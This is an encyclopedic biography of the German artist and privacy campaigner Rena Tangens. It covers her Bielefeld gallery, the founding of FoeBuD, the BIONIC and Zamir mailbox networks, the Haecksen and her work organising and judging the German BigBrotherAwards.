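# Rena Tangens: artist, co-founder of FoeBuD and Digitalcourage campaigner

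## Her art, the Bielefeld gallery and the founding of FoeBuD

Rena Tangens (born 1960 in Bielefeld) is a German artist and campaigner for privacy and civil rights. In 1987 she co-founded the association FoeBuD, renamed Digitalcourage in 2012. She is best known for the German BigBrotherAwards, annual negative prizes for privacy violations, which she has organised and helped to judge since 2000. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's speaker biography, *Rena Tangens*, credits her with coining the word Datenkrake ("data kraken") in 2001 for an organisation that gathers personal data greedily. Her political work began in an art gallery, and most of her biographies still list "artist" first.

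### Art d'Ameublement

Tangens worked with experimental film, video and free radio, which volunteers run outside public and commercial broadcasting. This comes from two short biographies, one in a Montreal talk announcement, Studio XX's *Femmes Branchées #46*, and the other in an online art encyclopedia, Monoskop's *Rena Tangens*. They share several phrases, so they probably go back to the same text, and neither names or dates any of the works. Western Front's *Rena Tangens*, an archive entry from an artist-run centre in Vancouver, also lists performance, network art and correspondence art, in which artists make work by exchanging letters and objects through the post.

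More is on record about the earlier years of padeluun, the artist who set up the gallery with her and uses only this pseudonym in public. He came from the West Berlin underground film scene. According to Digitalcourage's shop description of *Alle Macht der Super8*, a DVD of films from that scene, he put out a call in January 1981 for home-made films on Super 8. The format was cheap and required no training. Film-makers left their reels at a Berlin café, and padeluun took nine hours of them on tour through West Germany, Austria and Switzerland with 400 marks from the welfare office. One of the films was his own, but he was mostly collecting other people's work and finding an audience for it, much as he and Tangens later did in Bielefeld.

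They began Art d'Ameublement there in 1984 as both an art project and a gallery. The name comes from the French composer Erik Satie (1866–1925), who in 1917 coined the phrase *musique d'ameublement*, "furniture music". He meant music that furnishes a room while the people in it do something else. Satie gave the label to only five short pieces, including "Phonic tiling", for a lunch or a civil wedding, and a "wall-lining" for a senior official's office. Each piece is built on one short fragment that the players repeat as often as they like, as the book chapter *Furniture Music* explains, so anyone who listens closely soon gets bored. At the one documented performance in Satie's lifetime, in a Paris gallery in 1920, the musicians played during the intervals of a comedy while the organisers invited the audience to look at an exhibition of children's drawings.

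From this Tangens took what she calls "frame design". The Heinrich Böll Foundation mentions the concept directly after Satie and says she has applied it to technology and political change, but doesn't define it. The connection is easy to infer. Satie's composer supplies the surroundings instead of being the centre of attention, and the guests decide what the occasion is about. In the same way, an artist can design a setting (a gallery, a series of evenings, later a computer network) and let other people decide what to do in it.

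Tangens stated the idea most clearly when writing about software. In *40 Years of the German Privacy Movement*, Tangens (2020) wrote of the computer networks she helped to build from 1989 that the technology "created the framework for others to become active and communicate". She added that this was a form of power, and that she and her colleagues wanted to protect users from it. Her position differs somewhat from Satie's, because people who use a network depend on its designers' choices, while his guests could ignore the music and lose nothing.

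### The hackers' visit of 1985

The gallery's most consequential guests came in 1985, when it showed members of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association based in Hamburg, at work on computers. Digitalcourage wrote in *Member in the Spotlight* (2021), a self-portrait for the European umbrella group EDRi, that the gallery hosted the club "as an exhibit". *Going Dutch (but sadly no French kissing)*, an English-language press article in FoeBuD's archive, instead reports that the artists invited the hackers to make an installation with them.

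According to Tangens, who gives the fullest account, the visitors began by opening the gallery's telephone connection box and wiring a computer to the line. Their modem, which turned data into signals the telephone line could carry, was home-made and built into a coffee mug. They then used Datex-P, the post office's data network, to explore distant computers. One of these belonged to the *Washington Post*, and the people in the gallery could read the next day's news on it.

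The visitors also had a computer draw a Mandelbrot image, a fractal that shows new detail at every magnification. For each point in the picture, the computer applies a short formula repeatedly and colours the point according to whether the resulting numbers stay small or grow without limit. This requires so many repetitions that the picture took a day and a half to draw in 1985.

West Germany's post office, the Bundespost, held a monopoly on telecommunications. According to *Gebremste Vernetzung* (Roehr, 2018), a study of how the monopoly slowed computer networking, the Bundespost allowed only its own modems on the telephone network. A museum's catalogue entry on museum-digital describes a slightly looser rule, under which the post office had to test and approve a modem first, and adds that the approved ones were very expensive and out of date. The Chaos Computer Club therefore designed its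 own modem in 1984 and sold it as a kit for 300 marks. The user pressed the telephone receiver into two rubber seals made for toilets, which gave the device its nickname, *Datenklo* ("data loo").

Tangens stresses that looking into other people's servers was not illegal, because legislators had not yet realised that anyone could do it. She may well be right about that, but by Roehr's description of the rules, connecting a modem in a coffee mug to the phone line was not allowed.

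The details of the mug and the newspaper come from Tangens's own account, written 35 years later. The press article and Digitalcourage's self-portrait also describe the visit and its effect on the gallery, but both rely on the group's own memory. Tangens remembers the reaction in the room best. She writes that she was fascinated by the possibilities of the networks and equally by "the shining eyes of the people who were present".

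### Public Domain and FoeBuD

According to Tangens, some of the young visitors of 1985 became the core of a group that ran a series of events called Public Domain and founded FoeBuD in Bielefeld in 1987. She says the title of the series meant both that anyone could come, with or without knowledge of computers, and that the subjects were public affairs, which she thought citizens should look into.

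Public Domain took place once a month. The press article in FoeBuD's archive describes the meetings as they were some years later, in the Bunker Ulmenwall, a Bielefeld jazz club. Each meeting had a different speaker, and subjects included encryption, computer networks and the German intelligence services. A member whom the article identifies only as Christian insisted that FoeBuD was not a classic computer club. He said it brought together people from very different parts of society, some from the peace movement and some "pure technical hackers", and that good ideas came out of the mixture. As far as one can judge from outside, this was frame design in practice. Several biographies describe Tangens as the organiser or curator of the series.

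The association's full name was *Verein zur Förderung des öffentlichen bewegten und unbewegten Datenverkehrs*, roughly "Association for the Promotion of Public Moving and Unmoving Data Traffic". The name parodied those of the Bundespost, the state post office, which ran the telephone system and gave its services and equipment long official names with ugly abbreviations. The club's members were plugging unapproved devices into Bundespost sockets. EDRi (2012) called the name "a quickly constructed satirical acronym".

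The founders presented FoeBuD's humorous name as if it were serious. Issue 31 of the Chaos Computer Club's magazine included the group under its full name in a list of hacker groups, with a telephone number and office hours, Tuesday to Friday from two to six. Thealit's *Rena Tangens*, a biography from a 2006/2007 programme on women and digital media, gives the name in English as "Club of the friendly genius", which is unrelated to the German words. By 2021 Digitalcourage was advising readers not to ask what the letters had stood for.

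### The census and her motive

The West German government planned a national census for the early 1980s, and it met with resistance far beyond the left. Tangens gives three reasons why the protest grew so fast: the census affected everybody, officials would come to people's homes with questionnaires, and machines would process the answers at a time when "computer" still meant a large mainframe that somebody else controlled. Opponents called for a boycott, and several of them challenged the census law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

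On 15 December 1983 the court stopped the census and recognised a right to informational self-determination, the right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's own data. The judges derived it from two articles of the constitution, on human dignity and on the free development of the personality. They argued that people who cannot tell who knows what about them, and who suspect that the authorities record and store unusual behaviour, will try not to stand out and may stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' group. The judges counted this as a loss to the individual and to democracy, which needs citizens who take part.

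After the ruling, the government held a revised census in 1987, with personal details kept apart from the other answers, and the protests returned. Some people refused to open the door, covered the name beside their doorbell or shared tips on making the forms unreadable for machines. That December, a survey by the Emnid Institute found that misuse of data ranked fourth among West Germans' fears, behind war, unemployment and environmental destruction.

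FoeBuD was founded in the same year. Tangens lists it among the data protection and civil rights groups that made the 1980s so active, along with the Chaos Computer Club and an association of computer scientists for peace. By her account, FoeBuD came out of the gallery. She uses the census to explain why it found a public that already cared, but does not claim that the census led to its founding.

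Her own motive goes back to her schooldays, when, she writes, committed teachers taught her about the rule of law and totalitarianism. She wondered how the Nazis had been able to seize power and murder millions of people, and decided to do something to prevent it from happening again. In her view, registration of the population was one of the main preconditions of the crime. The Nazis passed a census law on 12 April 1933, within weeks of disempowering parliament, and started counting in June. For the 1939 census they added a second card, which asked whether any of a person's four grandparents was Jewish. People handed it over in a separate envelope, so their answers looked anonymous but were not, and false statements carried heavy penalties. IBM's German subsidiary supplied the punch-card machines that made it possible to sort a whole population quickly.

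Tangens concludes that nobody should register people on this scale again, "not even in a democratic state". She objects to the lawful use of such data as well as its abuse, arguing that whoever has the data has power over the people in it, and that reducing people to figures makes it easier to harm them without scruple. She goes further than the constitutional judges, who accepted that a modern state collects data and set conditions for it. The 1987 census went ahead under those conditions. Her position is easier to defend if one considers who might inherit a register, and not only who holds it now. In the same essay she asks what a modern dictatorship could do with advanced computers, databases, AI and big data.

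All of this is her own later explanation, written for a German-Israeli series of papers. She remarked that the historical background seemed particularly interesting in such a dialogue, so the occasion may account for some of the weight she gives to the Nazi years.

### The art after 1987

Tangens kept working as an artist alongside the association. In 1987, according to Thealit, she brought the first modem to documenta, the contemporary art exhibition in Kassel, and to Ars Electronica, the art and technology festival in Linz. Studio XX and Monoskop mention only documenta. In 1988 she was artist in residence in Canada at the invitation of the Canada Council, the country's public arts funder. The claims about the modem and the residency rest on her biographies alone. The Western Front entry shows that a Canadian art centre knew her work, but it contains nothing about a residency. It is also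 hard to check whether her modem was the first, since another artist or a technician could have brought one to Kassel without leaving a record.

The "evolutionäre zellen" ("evolutionary cells") prize of 2004 is slightly better documented, because the biographies name the institutions that awarded it: the Karl Ernst Osthaus Museum and the Neue Gesellschaft für Bildende Kunst, an art association. Thealit adds that Tangens and padeluun received it for their complete works since 1984. That period includes the gallery, FoeBuD, its computer networks and the first BigBrotherAwards, so the judges may have regarded the activism as part of the art. The biography in transmediale's *Rena Tangens* also lists the prize, but doesn't give the judges' reasons.

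In 2007, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia gave Tangens its scholarship for female media artists. The funding office's page, medienwerk.nrw's *Rena Tangens*, lists the jury members as Inke Arns, the director of a media art association in Dortmund, and the artists Cornelia Sollfrank and Rosa Barba. Tangens had proposed a project called "Citizens need parks, netizens need privacy" ("netizens" are citizens of the internet). It referred explicitly to Frederick Law Olmsted, the nineteenth-century landscape architect who co-designed New York's Central Park. The title suggests that people online need privacy for much the same reason that city dwellers need open ground laid out for them, where they can do as they like.

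The jurors started from a remark by the media theorist Lev Manovich that "augmented" space, physical space with a layer of data over it, is also monitored space. They expected the project to examine how being watched, or expecting to be, changes how people behave, and to point out technical, political and artistic ways to resist the loss of informational self-determination. The constitutional judges had reasoned in nearly the same way about observation and behaviour in 1983. The jurors also saw her as extending into the media the "social sculpture" of Joseph Beuys, the German artist who held that society is a work that everyone helps to shape. They called the result a decidedly political form of "relational aesthetics", a term for art made from interactions between people. Her work arguably has more in common with Beuys than with Satie, since Beuys wanted the public to take part. The jurors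 were judging a proposal, though, so their statement is evidence of how specialists understood her aims in 2007, not of what the finished project achieved.

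## Building citizens' computer networks

The largest setting Tangens helped create for other people was a computer network. From 1989 she and padeluun ran BIONIC, a mailbox in Bielefeld, and she also worked on Zerberus, the software that BIONIC and many similar systems used. "Mailbox" was the German word for a bulletin board system, a computer that answered telephone calls from other computers and stored private messages and public posts for the callers. Two American hobbyists, Ward Christensen and Randy Suess, wrote a program for this in 1978. Mailboxes filled a gap in Germany, where around 1985 almost nobody outside large companies, universities and the military could get an e-mail address.

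### How a mailbox worked

A user around 1990 needed a home computer, a modem and a telephone line. The computer dialled the mailbox, and the user logged in with a name and password. Users could then read their private messages, write to other people, or read and post on public boards, which the operator had sorted by topic. A mailbox with one line could serve only one caller at a time, so other callers got the engaged tone. Callers paid normal telephone charges, so many dialled in at night, when rates were lower, as Erdogan (2021) explains in *Avantgarde der Computernutzung*, a history of hackers in the two German states. Later users saved money with programs that fetched everything new within minutes and hung up, so they could read and reply offline.

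Operators had to get the mailbox to answer the telephone automatically without breaking the post office's ban on private equipment. Hackers argued that a device that only lifted the receiver was not connected to anything, and that even a trained cat might do it. Erdogan quotes the solution that the Chaos Computer Club's magazine considered the most original in 1985. When the telephone rang, a model locomotive set off and hoisted a small sandbag on a pulley, presumably off the telephone's cradle, and it reversed to hang up.

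A single mailbox mostly served its own town. Operators who used the same software could link their mailboxes into a network, because the computers could phone each other and swap new posts automatically. A post from Bielefeld spread from one mailbox to the next until all of them had a copy. The network had no central computer to switch off, and users could read posts from the whole country for the price of a local call. The Zerberus network, Z-Netz, had about 80 mailboxes in 1990.

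/CL was a set of boards on politics, the environment, peace and human rights, formed in 1991 when political and environmental groups merged their boards. Many Zerberus mailboxes carried it alongside their other boards. Peter Lokk, who co-founded one of the first Zerberus mailboxes in Munich, wrote a chronology of the network that Hooffacker (2008) published in *Wem gehört das Internet?*. According to Lokk, nearly 100 mailboxes carried the boards in 1991, and by 1993 there were more than 200, with about 20,000 participants in seven European countries. Tangens, also an organiser, estimates that all the independent networks together had roughly 100,000 participants in the German-speaking countries in the early 1990s.

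The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev showed why having many routes was useful. The plotters controlled the lines from Moscow to foreign countries, but according to Hooffacker's volume, mailbox operators passed the news through Belarus and Estonia to Helsinki, and from there to London, Los Angeles, Hanover and Munich.

### Running BIONIC

BIONIC almost certainly started in 1989, though the date is sometimes given as 1987, probably because FoeBuD began then. Tangens herself gives 1989. Erdogan writes that Tangens and padeluun decided to pool their money for a mailbox computer on the way home from the Chaos Computer Club's 1988 congress, and that somebody donated a computer a little later. The club holds its congress in late December, so BIONIC can hardly have started before 1989. Erdogan's source is a recording about FoeBuD, which may well rest on the founders' memory too.

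The machine stood in a basement in Bielefeld, and the two artists checked it every day. Users shared the running costs through a small monthly fee. Tangens doesn't give the amount, but Lokk says such mailboxes were free or charged five to ten marks a month. BIONIC had no advertising, and Tangens stresses that nobody spied on the users. padeluun later wrote that the network was meant to carry "sensible" content rather than serve technology for its own sake.

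The German mailbox operators met twice a year to discuss rules of behaviour, new boards and political subjects. According to Tangens, data protection came up often because the operators knew the problem from their own experience. She says the networks had no editors and no censorship, "but there were rules". In practice, operators had a good deal of power. Erdogan notes that they removed illegal posts, partly to keep the authorities from closing the mailbox, and that hackers disliked any further interference.

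Anyone could use the technology, including people the founders detested. By 1993 right-wing extremists were building a mailbox network, the Thule-Netz, having copied the idea of networking from the citizens' groups of the 1980s. When tabloids reported that autumn on pornography and neo-Nazis in mailboxes, operators in Munich and Nuremberg answered that /CL had nothing of the kind, only well-tended information. That may have been true, but someone had to manage that information, so the phrase "no censorship" should be read with some caution.

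### Zerberus and its privacy design

Tangens and her colleagues did not invent the Zerberus program, which Lokk's Munich mailbox was already using in November 1987. Tangens writes that the Bielefeld group soon came into close contact with the programmers, who were very open to new ideas. Thealit dates her software design for the program to 1990–1996, while transmediale says she worked on it from 1989. The Austrian institute IMA's biography calls her part of the development team, which is probably the safest description. None of these sources says which features were her idea.

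Tangens stresses that users needed their password to open their personal mailbox, which she says kept even the operators from reading their messages. She also stresses that users could not see who else was online unless that person had chosen to show it. She regards these features as early cases of "privacy by design", which builds data protection into the technology itself, and "privacy by default", in which the standard settings protect people who never change them. The Canadian privacy commissioner Ann Cavoukian later popularized the first term.

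Tangens does not explain how the password kept the operators out. An operator owns the computer and can open any file on its disk, so a password check at login would not have been enough. If her claim is right, the program must also have encrypted the stored messages. That would have protected users from a nosy operator and anyone who copied or confiscated the disk. Hiding users' online status protected them from each other, for instance from someone who wanted to know when they were at home.

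These features left much exposed. Every reader could see public posts, and the software still had to identify who was logging in and where to deliver each message. A private message to another town passed through other operators' computers, where the recipient's password did not protect it. The Chaos Computer Club had recommended pseudonyms as early as 1984, but said they made sense only if people used them from the start and every time.

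Users closed part of the gap by encrypting their own messages. PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), which the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, gives each user a pair of keys. Anybody can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it, so the operators in between cannot read it. They can still see who is writing to whom. FoeBuD published a German manual for the program. This fits Erdogan's account of Tangens and padeluun, who noticed how hard the jargon was while they were publishing a mailbox handbook. They set out to explain mailboxes more simply, beginning with information on encryption.

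Burkhard Luber, a peace activist who ran a mailbox in Cologne, complained that Zerberus was awkward to use and didn't reach far enough beyond its region. He asked why anyone would reinvent the wheel with a German system. His complaint about reach had merit, since FidoNet, an American hobby network, linked about 5,000 computers worldwide by the early 1990s. But local mailboxes offered discussions in German about local matters, and a separate program gave its designers control over privacy.

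### The Haecksen

Tangens thought the jargon also kept women out. At the end of the 1980s she helped introduce the word *Haecksen* for women hackers, a pun on "hacker" and *Hexen*, the German for witches. A group within the Chaos Computer Club's circle took the name. transmediale says she founded it with Barbara Thoens in 1988, while IMA gives the year as 1989. Erdogan dates the first official meeting to the club's congress of December 1989, where fifteen women took part in a workshop on "feminine computer handling". Tangens and Thoens may have had the idea a year earlier, perhaps at the previous congress, but there is no independent evidence of this.

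In her report on the workshop, which the club's magazine printed in 1990, Tangens criticised men's "feature fetishism", the urge to have everything higher, faster and further. She considered it less common among women and thought it made it harder for them to enter a field that men already occupied. She found it in how men talked about computers with each other and with female colleagues, and in official documentation and manuals. She added that the club and its congress were probably no exception. She ended by citing the Italian politician Ilona Staller's remark that women would not have equality until completely incompetent women also held the highest posts.

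She and padeluun applied the criticism to their own system. In BIONIC's texts they counted "calls" instead of "callers", because the usual German word for callers is masculine, and they avoided technical jargon in their handbooks where they could. In 2000 she returned to the subject in the essay "Alice im Cyberspace", which IMA describes as being about androcentrism (taking men as the norm) on the net.

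Erdogan doubts the supposed difference between the sexes. She finds that men and women in the scene shared many aims. When arguing for bringing more women to computers, both also relied on stereotypes, such as the sensible, sociable woman and the man lost in his machine. One member told her that the Haecksen are still a small group and less important than people think. The proportion of women among German hackers hardly changed before the early 1990s. But Tangens's point about manuals doesn't depend on any natural difference, because jargon excludes newcomers of either sex, and in 1990 most women were newcomers.

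### Zamir

The Zamir ("for peace") network connected people on opposite sides of the Yugoslav wars. From the summer of 1991, fighting destroyed many telephone lines between Croatia and Serbia, and callers overloaded the rest. In 1992 the Croatian government cut telephone links with Serbia, according to a *Los Angeles Times* article in FoeBuD's archive. People on both sides could still phone other countries, so a computer abroad could pass messages between them.

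The project was Eric Bachman's. Nettime reports that he was an American who had refused to fight in Vietnam and had worked as a peace activist in Bielefeld for over 20 years. This background helps to explain BIONIC's involvement. Zagreb's Antiwar Campaign invited him to a seminar in September 1991. In *ZaMir*, a report he wrote in January 1996 and a blog later reposted, Bachman (2005) credits peace groups in Ljubljana, Zagreb and Belgrade with suggesting the project.

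In October 1991 groups abroad began to relay faxes between Zagreb and Belgrade, but this was expensive and the copies were hard to read, as Multiplace notes. That winter Bachman handed out modems but found the local mailboxes too unreliable to carry the messages. In July 1992 he therefore helped install new mailboxes in Zagreb and Belgrade, on borrowed computers and telephone lines that the peace groups needed during the day. A letter from Zagreb stayed on the computer until night, then went by telephone to a mailbox in Vienna and on to Belgrade, where it usually arrived by morning.

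Some accounts date Zamir to 1991 and others to 1992 because the aid project began in 1991 and the network in the summer of 1992. The network began in July according to Bachman and in June according to a *Wired* article in the same archive.

At the end of 1993, BIONIC replaced Vienna and became the network's central server. Tangens dates the network to 1992–1996 and calls BIONIC the node that connected it, but she does not mention Vienna, so her account makes Bielefeld's part look longer than it was. BIONIC also did much of the dialling, because from late 1994 a call from Germany to Zagreb cost less than one in the other direction. Ljubljana and Sarajevo joined in early 1994, Pristina in October 1994 and Tuzla in the spring of 1995. By the end of 1995 the public network had more than 2,500 users, about 500 of them organisations.

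Sarajevo was under siege, and Bachman waited weeks for a United Nations flight before he could bring in a notebook computer and a modem. A satellite telephone did not work with modems. Within three weeks he and a local organisation had found a used computer, a telephone line and an erratic electricity supply. The server reached Bielefeld through Geneva, where an aid agency's computer could get calls through to Sarajevo. Later the team kept the server running through power cuts with two lorry batteries, which lasted ten to fifteen hours.

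In April 1995, The Christian Science Monitor's *A Few Bytes Go a Long Way in Bosnia* reported that Sarajevo's single line had about 500 users and carried the equivalent of 400 pages of data a day. By January 1996 there were three public lines, though not all of them always worked. Bachman calculated that one line could normally serve 25 to 50 people who read and wrote while connected, but 100 to 200 if they fetched their mail in bundles and hung up. German users had adopted this method to save on telephone bills, while in Sarajevo most people depended on it to get through at all.

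Many people used the network to look for each other. The Independent described a man in San Francisco asking after a childhood friend, a doctor, in a message that appeared on a screen in the crowded Sarajevo office. A woman in the room knew the doctor and thought the family had been planning to go to the United States or Sweden. Slavin (1996) reported in *Bosnia calling* that somebody in Tuzla sent subscribers around the world a 19-word message that ended "So write before I get killed".

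Tangens writes that running the node was a great responsibility and one more reason to take data protection seriously. All the Zamir mailboxes used Zerberus, but the software could protect only people who had their own access. In Sarajevo many users had no computer and typed their letters at the office, as Bachman mentions in FoeBuD's *COMMUNICATIONS AID in the post Yugoslavia countries*, an earlier version of his report. In Zagreb the operator, Srdjan Dvornik, printed messages for people without e-mail and mailed them. He told the *Los Angeles Times* (1995) that he did so without reading them, though his correspondents could not verify this.

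Thealit lists the construction of Z-Netz, /CL and Zamir among Tangens's achievements, which overstates her role if it means she built them alone. Lokk and his colleagues in Munich were building their part of /CL before BIONIC existed, and Bachman and the local operators built Zamir. Tangens helped to run the computer that carried Zamir's traffic during its busiest years, and worked on the program used at both ends. According to Monoskop, an organisation called ZaMirNET carried on the name until it ran out of money in 2016.

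### Why the work stopped

Tangens blames the web and AOL for the end of the mailbox years. The web's graphical interface made the net attractive to big business and advertisers from 1993. AOL, the American online service, then brought in millions of people with free discs in computer magazines. She writes that these newcomers did not know how easily somebody could read their e-mail or log what they did online. Nobody told them, and they had no rules of behaviour to learn and no share in running the system. By the end of the 1990s there was no longer a market for privacy-friendly access software, so she and her colleagues could not build data protection into programs that people would use.

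The timing fits, since Thealit dates the end of her work on Zerberus to 1996, and Lokk's chronology records money troubles at the Munich association in the same year. But the chronology also shows operators moving to the internet. In 1996 the Munich mailbox split off from its association as a business, and in 1997 it began selling internet access, domains and web space. The /CL boards outlived the dial-in mailboxes and were still available through web portals in 2007. The networks' own users and operators wanted the web too, so AOL was not the only cause of the change.

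Users had paid for a small system, known who ran it and been able to argue with that person about the rules, but this arrangement disappeared. Tangens and her colleagues could no longer influence the software that most people used, and from 2000 they put public pressure on the companies and authorities that collected people's data, beginning with the first German BigBrotherAwards.

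## The BigBrotherAwards: organiser and juror since 2000

The German awards grew out of a telephone call in 1999. The journalist Christiane Schulzki-Haddouti was writing an article for the technology news site Heise about the British Big Brother Awards, which Simon Davies of the campaign group Privacy International had started the year before. She rang FoeBuD to ask why Germany had no such awards and whether the association would organise them. According to Tangens, they agreed immediately. The article then appeared under the headline "We will do it", which committed them to organising the awards.

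The first ceremony took place in Bielefeld in 2000. The journalist Detlef Borchers recalls in *Data protection over the long haul* that it was held in a small cellar. FoeBuD paid for the mailing, the website and the research from its own funds, and everyone worked as a volunteer. One award went to Eckart Werthebach, Berlin's senator of the interior, for extending telephone surveillance with IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a mobile phone mast to identify nearby phones. Television reporters came, as did a staff writer from *Le Monde*, who called the prizes "the Oscars for surveillance", a phrase the organisers still use.

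Groups in 19 countries have given such awards at some point. EDRi's *Czech Big Brother Awards 2025* (2026) records that a Czech group has now held the 21st edition of its awards, so Borchers isn't quite right that the awards outside Germany stopped long ago.

### How the jury chooses

Each year the organisers receive several hundred suggestions, ranging from short e-mails to whole dossiers. The suggestions come from cheated customers, employees whose bosses spied on them, system administrators, programmers and civil servants. The organisers follow the leads and do their own research, and a week before the ceremony they invite the winners to collect the prize. At the ceremony a speaker, usually a juror, sets out the charges in a *Laudatio*, although the term normally means a speech in praise of a prizewinner. The texts go online, and recent ones have footnotes, so readers can check many of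 the claims.

FoeBuD decided at the start to share the judging with other groups, and the first jury included people from the Chaos Computer Club, the computer scientists' peace group FIfF, the German Association for Data Protection and the International League for Human Rights. By 2005 there were eight jurors from seven organisations, with Tangens and padeluun sitting for FoeBuD, according to Humanistische Union's *BigBrotherAward 2005 für einen Wiederholungstäter*. The jury has since shrunk. The awards' official page, BigBrotherAwards (2026), lists Tangens, the lawyer Elisabeth Niekrenz, Frank Rosengart of the Chaos Computer Club and Thilo Weichert, a former data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, along with a guest speaker and a guest group. Weichert has also been on Digitalcourage's board since 2024, so two of the four regular jurors now help lead the association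 that runs the awards.

Tangens explained the criteria to the artist Cornelia Sollfrank (2001) in *Nobody wants that honour*, an interview held at a hackers' camp in the Netherlands in August 2001. A winner may have misused existing data, extended surveillance or built something that makes new abuses possible. The jury also considers how widespread a practice is and how easy the problem is to explain to the public. The practice need not be illegal. Tangens said that enforcing the law was the job of the data protection authorities, and that the jury wanted to show where the law would have to change in three or four years. An award is therefore the jury's opinion about what should be allowed, and a company can't rebut it just by showing that it obeyed the law.

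She also had doubts about the name. Orwell's Big Brother stands for an all-powerful police state, but she was equally worried about companies, whose methods were often more subtle.

The word *Datenkrake* ("data octopus") suits companies better than "Big Brother" does. The Heinrich Böll Foundation credits Tangens with coining it in 2001, the year after the first ceremony. The credit comes from a speaker biography, and a single earlier use in print would disprove it. The word caught on. In late 2012 the headline of a call for nominations, *Nominierungen für die Big Brother Awards 2013*, ended with the wish that the worst *Datenkraken* might win, and a 2025 headline in the technology magazine t3n called the prize the "Datenkraken-Oscar".

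### Payback, the Privacy Card and Metro

Payback, Germany's largest loyalty card scheme, received one of the first awards. By the summer of 2001 it had 12 million members, and its partners included supermarkets, petrol stations, chemists, bookshops and an internet provider. Tangens objected that anyone who merged the partners' data could build a comprehensive profile of a customer. New members signed once to confirm that their details were correct, once to accept the conditions, and once to let the company use their details for advertising and market research. Tangens told Sollfrank that the third signature released the company from data protection law. Her wording was loose, since the law itself allows people to consent, but it explains why she thought a lawful form deserved an award.

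FoeBuD also offered shoppers a way to spoil the profiles. Its "Privacy Card" let some 2,000 people collect points on a single Payback account. A profile is useful to advertisers because it links one person's purchases, such as groceries, petrol and books. The shared account mixed everyone's purchases together, so nobody could tell who had bought what.

In 2003 the jury gave an award to Metro, then the world's third-largest retail company by Tangens's account. Metro was testing RFID chips on goods in a supermarket in Rheinberg, near Duisburg. Each chip has a small antenna and answers a radio signal with its stored data. Unlike an ordinary bar code, which identifies a type of product, an RFID chip carries a serial number for the individual packet. A cashier has to hold a bar code in front of a scanner, but an RFID reader can read the chip without visible contact, so the customer may not notice.

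While the chips were only on the goods, the risk was mostly what Metro might do later. Early in 2004, FoeBuD discovered that the company had also put chips into the Payback cards it issued at the Rheinberg store, without telling customers. About 12,000 people were carrying one. A loyalty card is linked to a named account, so a chip in it makes it technically possible to recognise a particular customer at a distance, before he or she reaches the till. Tangens criticises Metro for hiding the chips, but doesn't claim that it used them to recognise customers in this way.

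FoeBuD took the story to the media, and the *Financial Times* reported it. It also demonstrated outside the supermarket, in what Tangens calls the first public protest against RFID anywhere. Metro eventually withdrew the cards. FoeBuD had just over 60 members at the time, and Tangens quotes *Der Spiegel* on the "unequal fight" between a handful of volunteers and companies worth billions.

Tangens was one of the campaigners, and she wrote this account 16 years later. She does not say why Metro put chips in the cards or why it took them back. The order of events makes it likely that the publicity forced the withdrawal, because the company had little other reason to recall thousands of cards it had just handed out. But the award alone didn't achieve this, since it was for the trial with the goods, and Metro recalled the cards only after somebody had found the hidden chips and people had protested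 in front of the shop. Tangens does not say that the trial with the goods ended.

### Her speeches

Tangens and padeluun gave the 2013 speech on Google together, and it was published as *Global Data Acquisition* (Tangens and padeluun, 2013). They refuse to list individual breaches and instead attack the business model. They argue that Google is an advertising company whose other services either collect information about the audience or improve the company's image. In their view, people can't protect themselves by publishing less, because most of the data comes from what they search for, click on and watch. They cite insiders who counted at least 57 signals by which Google could recognise users, many of which worked even when nobody had logged in. In March 2012 Google also merged the privacy policies of more than 60 services, which made it easier to link, for example, a work e-mail address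 with private videos.

Their second argument is that advertisers and website owners could hardly avoid Google, because it had over 90 per cent of the German search market. The speakers then repeat the reasoning of the 1983 census ruling, that people who feel watched hesitate to use their rights, and conclude that the matter is not a private bargain between Google and its users. They demand that politicians break up the company and that a European foundation use public money to maintain a search index open to all search engines.

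The index would help competitors directly, since a small company with a good idea would no longer have to catalogue the whole web first. The break-up is a weaker remedy for the loss of privacy, because several smaller companies could also live off advertising, and each would have the same reason to profile its users. On the BigBrotherAwards website, the organisers say that the demand received little attention until leading politicians repeated it in 2014, but they don't show that the politicians got it from them.

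In 2024 Tangens gave a BigBrotherAward to the trend of "technology paternalism", a term the researchers Sarah Spiekermann and Frank Pallas coined in 2005 for technology that overrides people for their own good. Tangens (2024) writes in *Technology Paternalism* that some of it is merely a nuisance, like the door alarm on a new German express train, which sounds at over 70 decibels. The railway introduced the alarm to help blind passengers, but a Swiss organisation for the blind complained that such signals were too loud and left people disoriented. Another of her examples is video refereeing in football, which measures offside to the centimetre with no tolerance.

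She considers convenient technology more dangerous, because people stop noticing that somebody else is deciding for them. Her main example is an AI phone without apps, which Deutsche Telekom presented as a prototype in February 2024. The user asks it to book a flight, a hotel and a good restaurant, and the software chooses. Tangens asks what "good" means here, and whether restaurants will pay to be recommended. She raises the same concern about news before an election. She adds that independent websites will lose their readers if people stop opening a browser, and that people lose skills they never practise, such as reading a map.

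Much of this is a warning about a product that was not yet on sale, and she had no evidence that anyone had bought a recommendation. The football example has little to do with privacy. But she is right to ask who pays for the answer, and a user who sees only one result cannot find out.

### How winners replied

Most winners do not attend the ceremony. By April 2013 only three had collected their award, according to EDRi's *Big Brother Awards Germany 2013* (2013), written by a member of Digitalcourage. Microsoft sent its data protection officer in 2002 to accept an award for lifetime achievement. Deutsche Telekom attended in 2008, after it had used telephone connection data to spy on its supervisory board. Tangens says the company had asked in confidence months before the ceremony whether it would win, because it could imagine that it deserved to. In 2019 the editor-in-chief of the news site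 Zeit Online came to make a statement.

The chemical company Bayer, which won for taking urine samples from its trainees for drug tests, did not reply. A group of ethical shareholders then transferred some Bayer shares to the organisers, which gave them the right to speak at the annual meeting. The organisers delivered the award there, before 5,000 shareholders instead of the 500 guests in Bielefeld.

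Others threatened legal action more or less openly. Tangens names Deutsche Post, the supermarket chain Lidl and Ditib, a Turkish religious organisation that won because its imams had spied on members of their communities. She says no threat has ever stopped an award, partly because of the association's finances. In 2001 it was applying for public funding for the awards. By 2020 it took no state money or sponsorship from large companies, and relied mainly on donations and the fees of nearly 3,000 members.

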